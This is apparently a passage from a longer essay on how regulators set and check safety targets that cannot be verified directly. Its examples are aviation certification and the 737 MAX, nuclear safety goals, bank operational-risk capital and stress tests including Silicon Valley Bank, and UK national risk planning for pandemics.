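Some theorists doubt that a panel can have a probability. Brothers cites Peter Morris, who argued that only individuals hold beliefs, so a group's probability is nobody's belief. Glenn Shafer replied that one person can be as divided as a committee. A regulator can use a pooled number without settling this dispute, but should also look at the separate answers, because the pooled number doesn't show whether the experts disagreed. The three engineers' geometric mean would also be 1 in 100,000 if each of them had given that estimate.

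## Numerical safety targets in aviation and the engineering rules behind them

The panel on reactor pipes estimated that the largest break would happen about once in 830 million reactor-years, and nobody can check whether that is right. Airliner manufacturers must likewise show that each failure that could destroy an aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test can confirm this, so aviation regulators also impose deterministic requirements, which a design must meet whatever the estimated probability.

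### The certification rule

A manufacturer cannot sell a large airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Section 25.1309 of the FAA's regulations covers systems such as hydraulics, electrical power and flight computers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and sort them by how bad the effects would be. Failures with worse effects must be less likely.

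| Class | Effect | How often it may happen | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few deaths or serious injuries | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
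| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits are approximate. Because component failure rates are seldom known precisely, a calculated probability of three in a billion can still meet a limit of "on the order of" one in a billion.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same classes and figures in CS-25, its rules for large aircraft. The European and American rules differed for some years on latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), American regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft on which one latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Europe adopted limits on such pairs in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024.

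Suppose a backup valve can stick without anyone noticing. If the chance that it is stuck at any given time is one in 1,000, and the main valve fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours. Under the old calculation, a backup that was stuck half the time would also have been acceptable, provided the main valve was reliable enough. The new rule limits the hidden failure and the remaining risk separately.

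### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible cause was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

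1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

None of these inputs was a measurement of Concorde. The figure of 100 failure conditions was assumed for convenience, and it matters because the limit applies to each condition separately. If a modern aircraft had 500 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, they would together cause an accident every two million hours, five times as often as the British intended. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit, but showing that each one meets it does not show that their combined risk meets the British target.

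The FAA says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In its first circular on the subject, in 1982, the FAA based the decision on the technical judgment of its pilots and engineers, with the calculations as an aid. It has kept the Concorde values since then because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That is a sensible reason to keep them, but it means the evidence of safety comes from the record rather than from the numbers.

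### No single failure may be catastrophic

The regulation also contains a requirement older than the numerical targets. Engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and the aircraft must be able to survive that failure. A manufacturer with excellent evidence that a valve fails once in 10 billion hours still can't let the aircraft depend on that valve alone. There is an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would agree they won't happen, but manufacturers may not claim it with a probability calculation.

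The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Three hydraulic lines count as a single line if one fire could cut them all, so the designer has to move them apart. This rule treats common-cause failures more strictly than a probabilistic risk assessment does. In a reactor assessment, for example, the analyst estimates what share of pump failures will affect both pumps.

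Someone still has to think of the common cause that could make all the redundant parts fail together. The sociologist John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) opens with an incident on 24 June 1982, when a British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia. Its four engines had looked like ample protection against losing one, but the ash stopped them all. The crew restarted them after gliding down out of the ash.

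For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead of a probability. Passengers may need this equipment in so many different situations that the agency could not define scenarios for a calculation.

### Why the target cannot be tested

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion flight hours without that failure. Accumulating those hours would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, or a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 200 years. The manufacturer needs the answer before the aircraft carries passengers.

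For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers get round this by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent channels. If two such channels each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that one channel fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 96,000 hours of testing, which a manufacturer can do with a few dozen units in a few months. The one-in-a-billion figure then depends on the channels being independent, which engineers can support by giving them separate wiring, power supplies and compartments.

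This isn't possible with software. Software never wears out, and a programming mistake is present from the first day but has no effect until some input exposes it. Two computers running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment. Butler and Finelli examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid so much testing.

Some hoped to extrapolate from the progress made in fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

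Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, the same three versions could fail as often as once in 100 hours. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more shared errors than independence predicts, because programmers who work separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

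A better result in such an experiment would not have helped much. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times as often as independence predicts. A team that tested the system for a century would most likely never see a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that although experiments can reveal that versions are not independent, they can never establish that the versions are independent enough.

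Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the question as one about belief. Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is

t / (t + s)

The assessor can give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of a billion more is one in 100,000. An assessor who starts out more confident will get a higher probability, but most of that confidence comes from the prior rather than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence to justify such a prior, including careful development and good experience with similar products, and found none strong enough.

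### Levels of rigour for software

The FAA therefore treats software differently. It accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and instead asks for "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more of this work the developer has to do.

The industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, sets 71 objectives for the developer to meet. Level C, for major failures, sets 62, and level E, for software that can't affect safety, sets none. The stricter levels also require more thorough testing. For a program that deploys the brakes if the wheels are down and the speed is low, level C requires tests that run every instruction at least once. Level A also requires tests showing that the wheels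 and the speed can each change the outcome on their own.

No formula converts level A into a failure rate of one in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Strigini (2025) recalls that Airbus sales talk in the 1980s put the chance of catastrophic failure in its computerised flight controls at one in a billion per flight, and that Bev Littlewood began asking how the company had turned that requirement into a fact.

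Strigini thinks a more modest claim can sometimes be defended. For example, an engineer might have good grounds to be 99% sure that a small program has no dangerous faults. There would then be at least a 99% chance that it never fails dangerously, however long it flies. That is useful to know, but it leaves up to a 1% chance that the program has a dangerous fault, and it doesn't show how often such a fault would cause a failure.

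### Downer's explanation of the safety record

Airliners are nonetheless very safe. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, about one for every million miles flown. Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that manufacturers achieve this level of reliability, which nobody can verify, mainly through experience with earlier aircraft rather than through calculation. They have spent about 70 years building variations on the same jetliner, so most of a new model has already flown for millions of hours on older ones. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, which exposes rare faults that no laboratory test would find. Investigators work out what caused each crash, and the whole industry corrects it. On this account, engineers can predict the failure rate of a new aircraft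 because the aircraft closely resembles older ones whose failure rates they know.

Downer concludes that other industries can't expect the same reliability just by copying aviation's paperwork. The world's civil nuclear reactors, for example, have run for about 175 million hours in total, roughly what the world's airliners fly every three years. Reactor designs also vary more, and no country would accept a series of meltdowns as a way to learn.

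But accident investigations and statistics don't show which crashes engineers prevented. An engineer who lists failure conditions may discover that two hydraulic lines pass through the same bracket, and move one before the aircraft flies. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in aviation and nuclear power, although its effect is hard to separate from that of better engines, navigation and training. Some big design changes have also gone well. The Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, used computers for much of the work previously done by the cables and pulleys that linked pilots to the control surfaces, and it went on to have a good safety record.

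This reply justifies safety analysis as a way of finding weaknesses, but it doesn't justify treating the one-in-a-billion figure as a measurement. Downer's case against doing so seems right. A regulator with no confidence in the final number could still have good reason to require the analysis behind it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX should have been safe on both accounts of aviation safety, because it was the latest version of an aircraft that had been in service since 1968 and its systems had gone through the FAA's process.

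Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which made the nose pitch up too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the outside of the fuselage that measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one at a time.

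Boeing's engineers classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in an extreme manoeuvre. Because they did not classify it as catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion target and the ban on single failures did not apply, and the design could depend on one sensor. The process also did not require a detailed fault analysis for a major failure, though such an analysis might have exposed the problem.

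The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement as a familiar stabiliser fault and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. An analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly if a fault is easy to recognise and the response isn't too demanding. The process thus in effect gave the pilots' response a probability of one, while assigning careful failure rates to valves and wires.

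On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered the MCAS software soon after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading triggered the same software. The two accidents killed 346 people. The same catastrophic failure had happened twice in under five months, although such a failure is supposed never to happen in the life of a fleet.

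Several official inquiries looked at how the design had passed:

- The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings to deal with as well.
- Indonesia's investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor, the assumptions about pilots and the absence of MCAS from the flight manual. They also found mistakes by the airline's crew and maintenance staff, and a badly calibrated replacement sensor.
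- A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing had presented information about MCAS in fragments, and that nobody had assessed it as one complete function. Boeing had raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, and some FAA staff did not know.
- A committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this on to the FAA.

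The committee also published a risk calculation that the FAA had made after the first crash. Drawing on experience by then, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and it issued instructions to pilots and relied on them to respond correctly.

The ban on single failures was sound, and would have prevented this design if Boeing had classified the failure correctly. But the classification relied on a prediction about how people would behave, which nobody had tested properly.

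The case gives Downer's argument mixed support. Slow design change can't protect passengers from a new function that a manufacturer presents as a small adjustment. Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS that way, since airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Heavy use did expose the fault quickly, but this was a terrible way to find a design error that a proper simulator test could have revealed. Investigators identified the fault and the industry corrected it, so MCAS now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. Congress told the FAA to pay more attention to such assumptions, and its current guidance emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times.

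### Fixed rules and safety goals for reactors

Nuclear regulators also started with fixed rules and added probabilities later. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes an early rule from a committee of advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the physicist Edward Teller led. It kept the public at a distance that depended only on the reactor's power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

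The formula required a distance of five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor, and would require about 17 miles for a large modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. The committee argued that its members knew too little to allow anything closer. The formula soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a huge and isolated weapons site in Washington State, where the required zones extended beyond the site's boundary.

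In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric, which ran the Hanford reactors, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small faults that would lead to it. The company gave up on realistic estimates after eight months. Its staff could not imagine all the possible paths to a disaster, the failure data did not suit the method, and the statisticians and engineers lacked each other's expertise.

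Regulators therefore relied on design-basis accidents, a fixed list of events that every plant had to withstand, such as a major pipe rupture or the loss of outside electrical power. The list left out events that engineers did not consider "credible", such as a meteor strike. Like Boeing's classification of MCAS, each exclusion was a judgment about likelihood that nobody had to write down as a number. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had included a tsunami, and the plant's owner later raised its assumed height to 5.7 metres, less than half the height of the wave that struck in 2011.

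Defence in depth is meant to limit the damage when such a judgment is wrong. Designers put several barriers between the fuel and the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a sealed steel circuit holds the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them both. Emergency cooling protects the barriers, and evacuation plans exist in case they all fail. Safety systems must also work despite any single failure, much as in aviation. At Fukushima, though, the layers were less independent than they looked, because the flooding cut the power that staff needed to protect all the barriers.

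In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals, which it set relative to other risks. For an average person living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from cancer. Americans then had about a five-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allows an added risk of about five in 10 million per year. Nobody could observe an effect that small in the population around a plant. The NRC's staff therefore mostly use a limit on how often core damage should occur, once in 10,000 reactor-years, which they can compare with the result of a probabilistic risk assessment.

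The Commission uses these goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and meeting them does not qualify a plant for a licence. In a 1995 policy statement, it called for more use of PRA wherever the methods and data were good enough, to complement the fixed requirements and support defence in depth. Under 1998 guidance, an owner who wants to change a plant has to show that the change adds little to the calculated risk and preserves defence in depth and adequate safety margins. The NRC can therefore reject a proposal to weaken the containment building even if the owner calculates almost no added risk.

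## Scenarios and stress tests in banking and national risk planning

The accidents that every reactor must withstand are scenarios, and bank supervisors and emergency planners also use scenarios, in two ways. Sometimes experts assign a probability to a scenario, such as a trader hiding enormous losses, and put it into a calculation, which will be wrong if the probability is wrong. In a stress test, an institution has to survive the scenario, and nobody needs to know how likely it is, but the test goes wrong if the real crisis is different.

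### Capital for a once-in-a-thousand-years loss

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, agrees international minimums for capital. Its 2004 agreement, known as Basel II, required banks to hold capital against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Under the most advanced option, a bank could use its own model to calculate the amount, which had to cover its total operational losses in all but one year in 1,000.

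No bank has records that long. Banks therefore combined their own losses with those of other banks and with scenarios, for which managers judged how often a certain kind of loss would happen and how large it would be. (Insurers price some rare disasters from similar judgments.)

Suppose the managers think that unauthorised trading will cost the bank at least $10 million once in 10 years and at least $100 million once in 100 years. An analyst has to extend these two judgments to once in 1,000 years. A common choice for large losses is a Pareto curve, on which a tenfold increase in the loss always makes it rarer by the same factor. With *x* in millions of dollars, the yearly frequency of a loss of at least *x* is

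0.1 × (10/x)ᵃ

The managers' second judgment determines *a*. Here *a* is 1, so the once-in-1,000-years loss is $1 billion. If years with two large losses are rare enough to ignore, the capital requirement is also $1 billion. In the table, the first judgment is fixed and the second varies.

| How often the managers expect a loss of at least $100 million | *a* | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 0.70 | $7.3 billion |
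| Once in 100 years | 1.00 | $1 billion |
| Once in 200 years | 1.30 | $345 million |

A fourfold difference in one judged frequency changes the capital by a factor of 21. A bank can't tell from experience which frequency is right, because it would have a 55% chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years if the true frequency were once in 50 years, and an 86% chance if it were once in 200. The capital also depends on the shape of the curve. If the frequency instead fell tenfold with every extra $90 million, a curve through the original two judgments would give only $190 million.

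A real bank had many such risks. Its computer simulated perhaps a million years, added up the losses in each, and found the total that only 1,000 of those years exceeded. The analysts had to decide whether large losses tend to occur in the same year. For ten risks like the one in the table's last row, the bank needs about $3.5 billion if it adds up their separate requirements, but only about $2 billion if the risks are independent. By the rule of three, confirming either figure from the bank's records would take about 3,000 years with no larger annual loss. The bank chose the assumptions itself, and a lower figure saved it money.

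In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach. It blamed the complexity of the models and the wide range of practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and weakened confidence in their capital ratios. The 2017 agreement replaced the models with a formula based on a bank's income and its average losses over ten years, though national regulators may leave out the losses. The formula is crude, and it does not lower the capital requirement for a bank that has just fixed a weakness. But since nobody could show that the models were accurate, the Committee probably lost little by no longer using them to set capital. The managers' discussions could still help a bank find a weak control.

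### From a recession to a capital ratio

A supervisory stress test starts with a scenario the regulator chooses. The US Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a hypothetical global recession. In this scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, and prices fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares.

The Federal Reserve's models then estimate how much the banks would lose on each kind of loan over nine quarters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the loss rate is 17.1% on credit cards, 9% on business loans and 1.5% on ordinary mortgages. The banks have about $1.2 trillion in credit card loans, so they would lose $203 billion on them. Loan losses come to $625 billion, and losses on trading, securities and other items bring the total to $708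 billion.

Revenue offsets the losses. Before losses, the 32 banks earn $719 billion more than they spend, which leaves them close to breaking even over the whole period. But they have to set money aside for bad loans early in the recession, while the revenue arrives gradually. Their combined capital therefore falls from 12.8% of assets to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. (Regulators weight the assets by risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.)

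Individual banks' results differ widely from the average. First Citizens, a bank based in North Carolina, earns $6.5 billion in the scenario against losses of $14.7 billion, and its capital ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%. The bank passes because the legal minimum is 4.5%. Under rules from 2020, the Federal Reserve normally turns the fall in a bank's ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, into an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer. For First Citizens, adding the fall of 4.5 points to the 4.5% minimum would mean holding at least 9%.

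This calculation uses no probability, but officials still had to decide how bad a recession to imagine. If they had assumed a peak of 7% unemployment, the projected losses and the buffers would have been much smaller. The loss rates are also estimates, from models fitted to past recessions.

### Why the tests before 2008 gave no warning

Banks also ran stress tests before the financial crisis. In his speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, blamed their failure on short memories, neglected links between banks, and bad incentives.

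The decade before the crisis had been unusually calm, and banks had fitted their models to it. Since 1857, British economic growth had varied more than four times as much as in that decade, and unemployment about five times as much. Relying on recent data undermined even tests with a stated probability, such as the one-in-25-years stress that British regulators asked banks to simulate. The worst growth figure from the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but the average one-in-25-years figure over the full record was −3.8%. A bank that used only recent data could therefore satisfy the rule by simulating a mild recession.

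In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs reported price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If daily losses followed a bell curve, a loss of just over seven standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe. Haldane's explanation was that the model was wrong, and the formula of Ord and colleagues would support that explanation.

Banks also ran their stress tests as if other banks would be fine. Haldane recalculated a standard measure of a bank's potential losses for times when other banks were also in trouble, and it rose by around 40% for the median British bank. A bank that had borrowed more than 20 times its capital might not survive the additional loss.

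Haldane said in the speech that, some years before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker answered that nobody had a reason to run a severe test, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Later, when officials asked for a test based on a recession like the one then under way, some banks replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that they had been using stress tests to deal with their regulators rather than to manage risk.

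Haldane wanted the authorities to design severe scenarios that all banks would use, and to publish the results. Banks' reactions, such as selling assets or hoarding cash, would then feed into a second round of the test. Regulators have mostly adopted the common scenarios and the publication of results. The second round is much harder, and the American test still leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together.

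### The American test of 2009

By early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were solvent, so they assumed the worst. Supervisors responded by testing the 19 most important financial firms against a deeper recession than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. They checked the banks' data and assumptions and published each firm's result. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes this response in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

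The supervisors estimated that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion over two years. They told ten of the firms to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine of the ten found private investors. Bank shares recovered, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

The scenario was not especially extreme, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%. The test seems to have helped mainly by telling investors how large each bank's capital shortfall was. Stavros Peristiani and two fellow economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. The shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse.

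Share prices reflected both this information and the promise of public money, so they can't be used to separate the two effects. The government had promised capital to any of the firms that couldn't raise it privately, and Barr thinks this backstop played a big role. European supervisors published a test of 91 banks in July 2010 without an equally strong promise behind it, and only seven failed. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing results evidently does little good if the test is too easy or if no one can supply the capital that banks are found to lack.

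Large American banks have since raised their capital from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. Barr credits the stress tests with part of this increase, though other rules became stricter over the same years.

### Showing banks the test in advance

Once the stress test results directly set capital requirements, banks had more reason to complain about the results and more to gain from predicting them. Banking groups sued in December 2024. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with many of the banks' complaints, and in the ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, she criticised the programme's "limited transparency" and "unreasonable year-over-year volatility". In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models, invite comments on them and on the scenarios, and average each bank's results over two years.

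The Federal Reserve then suspended the link between the test and the requirements. In February it decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not change them (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, preferring requirements that reflected the banks' latest risks. On 30 September the board approved the reforms by six votes to one, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Averaging will start in 2028, according to Bao Yilong (2026) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the overall level.

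There is a reasonable case for openness, because a bank can't plan if its requirement jumps due to a quirk in a secret model, and outsiders may find mistakes the staff have missed. *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026) reports Bowman's view that the old framework was opaque and needlessly unpredictable.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that banks would buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. They would point out the errors that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the rest. They might also copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of improving their own, and then every bank would miss the same risks.

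Some banks had already gamed the test with less information. In the late 2010s they bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. This reduced their losses in the test by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the contracts would have become too expensive to renew. The new timetable may make such tactics easier, because the Federal Reserve published its draft 2026 scenario in October 2025 and the test started from the banks' capital at the end of that year.

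Barr also calculated that the proposed changes to the loss models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a new revenue model to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates.

Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital and to raise the fixed requirements instead. Supervisors could then change the scenario as often as they liked and would not need to publish it in advance. This looks like the better arrangement, because supervisors need a test that banks can't predict, while banks still need to know how much capital they will have to hold. Barr accepts the drawback that fixed requirements fit each bank's risks less closely.

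### Silicon Valley Bank and the reverse stress test

Even a severe scenario can omit the risk that causes a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

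The bank had grown quickly and was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. Taking it earlier would probably not have exposed the problem. In the 2022 scenario, as in most recessions, interest rates were low and bond prices rose. Similarly, in the 2026 scenario, short-term rates fall by 3.6 percentage points, and the banks whose capital reflects such changes gain about $43 billion, largely on their securities. The test also measures whether a bank can absorb losses, not whether it can pay depositors who all want their money at once.

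A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. Britain's financial regulator had proposed such tests in 2008, and Haldane supported them. For Silicon Valley Bank, a rough version takes a few lines. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion of shareholders' equity and $91 billion of bonds that it intended to hold until they matured. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts the value of such bonds by about 6%, or $5.5 billion. So

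16 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.9

and a rise of about three points would wipe out the equity. By the end of 2022 the loss on these bonds had already reached $15 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave it out of its capital as long as it didn't sell. The next step is to ask what could force a sale. More than 90% of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

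A stress test can show that a bank is vulnerable to rising interest rates without an estimate of how probable the rise is, but managers still have to decide whether the weakness is worth acting on. In 2021, after years of very low rates, a rise of three percentage points would have struck many of them as far-fetched. Managers can also ignore a bad result. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that when the bank's own tests showed problems, its managers switched to less cautious assumptions.

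Using several scenarios reduces the chance of missing the one that matters. The Federal Reserve has explored additional scenarios, including high inflation in a weak economy, but did not use them to set capital requirements.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

Governments also use scenarios to plan for emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, from floods to cyber attacks. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Official evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that using a reasonable worst case for every risk stops planners from comparing the best case of one with the worst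 case of another.

The register uses its scenarios in both ways. Experts judge how likely each one is, and emergency services, companies and charities prepare for it. The likelihood goes into one of five bands:

| Score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

A second score, also from 1 to 5, measures the harm. Touzet and colleagues call this semi-quantitative estimation, because it attaches numbers to judgments that are partly verbal. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local areas challenge the scores.

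The bands are easy to misread. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for attacks, because those threats change faster. A cyber attack with a 4% chance of happening in two years scores 3. If that rate continued, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would score 4 on the scale for floods. The bands are also wide. A new pandemic scores 4, which could mean anything from about once in 17 years to about once in 100.

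Each entry also gives only one level of harm, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's curve gives the chance of every level. A planner can't tell from the entry how much worse a slightly less likely flood would be. Excluding the "highly unlikely extremes" requires the same unwritten judgment of probability as choosing "credible" reactor accidents.

The register deliberately leaves out slow-moving problems, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and the evolving impact of AI, which have a separate analysis because they have no single moment of emergency. It also leaves out some very sensitive risks, which stay classified. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* pointed out that an earlier edition listed military attacks on Britain or its allies without scores.

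### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020, the register had separate scenarios for pandemic influenza and a new infectious disease. In the 2017 edition, influenza could make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people, while a new disease might infect several thousand and kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The officials had considered new diseases, but their reasonable worst case excluded the dangerous version. Under the method at the time, described in chapter 3 of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, they removed "highly implausible" versions of a risk and chose a challenging one from the rest. Outbreaks such as SARS in 2003, which infected only a handful of people in Britain, made a small outbreak look like the realistic case.

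In July 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry's first report concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on the influenza scenario. They assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so they planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths instead of trying to stop transmission. When Covid-19 arrived, the country had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and planners had given little thought to lockdowns. The inquiry also criticised planners for neglecting the most vulnerable people and the links between risks.

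The influenza scenario was deadlier than Covid-19 turned out to be, so making it more severe would not have helped. Planners made the wrong preparations because the scenario described a disease they thought they couldn't contain. Haldane mainly complained that banks' scenarios were too mild, but Britain's pandemic planning and Silicon Valley Bank both show that a severe scenario can test the wrong defences.

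The inquiry recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and considering prevention as well as response. The government has partly followed this advice. The 2026 register includes "disease X", an unknown pathogen, but its scenario still has up to half the population falling ill, the same share as in the old influenza plan. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) goes further, with separate scenarios for diseases that spread through the air, by contact, through blood or by insects. Hospitals need different equipment for each. Planners can also use robust decision making, which tests one plan against many possible futures, to find preparations that would be useful whichever disease came next.

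## Making decisions with a range instead of a single probability

A government can often decide whether to prepare for a disaster without knowing exactly how likely it is. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. If that chance is *p*, the measure pays for itself on average when

0.5 × p × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

or when *p* is above 0.2%. This is the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of a measure equals its cost.

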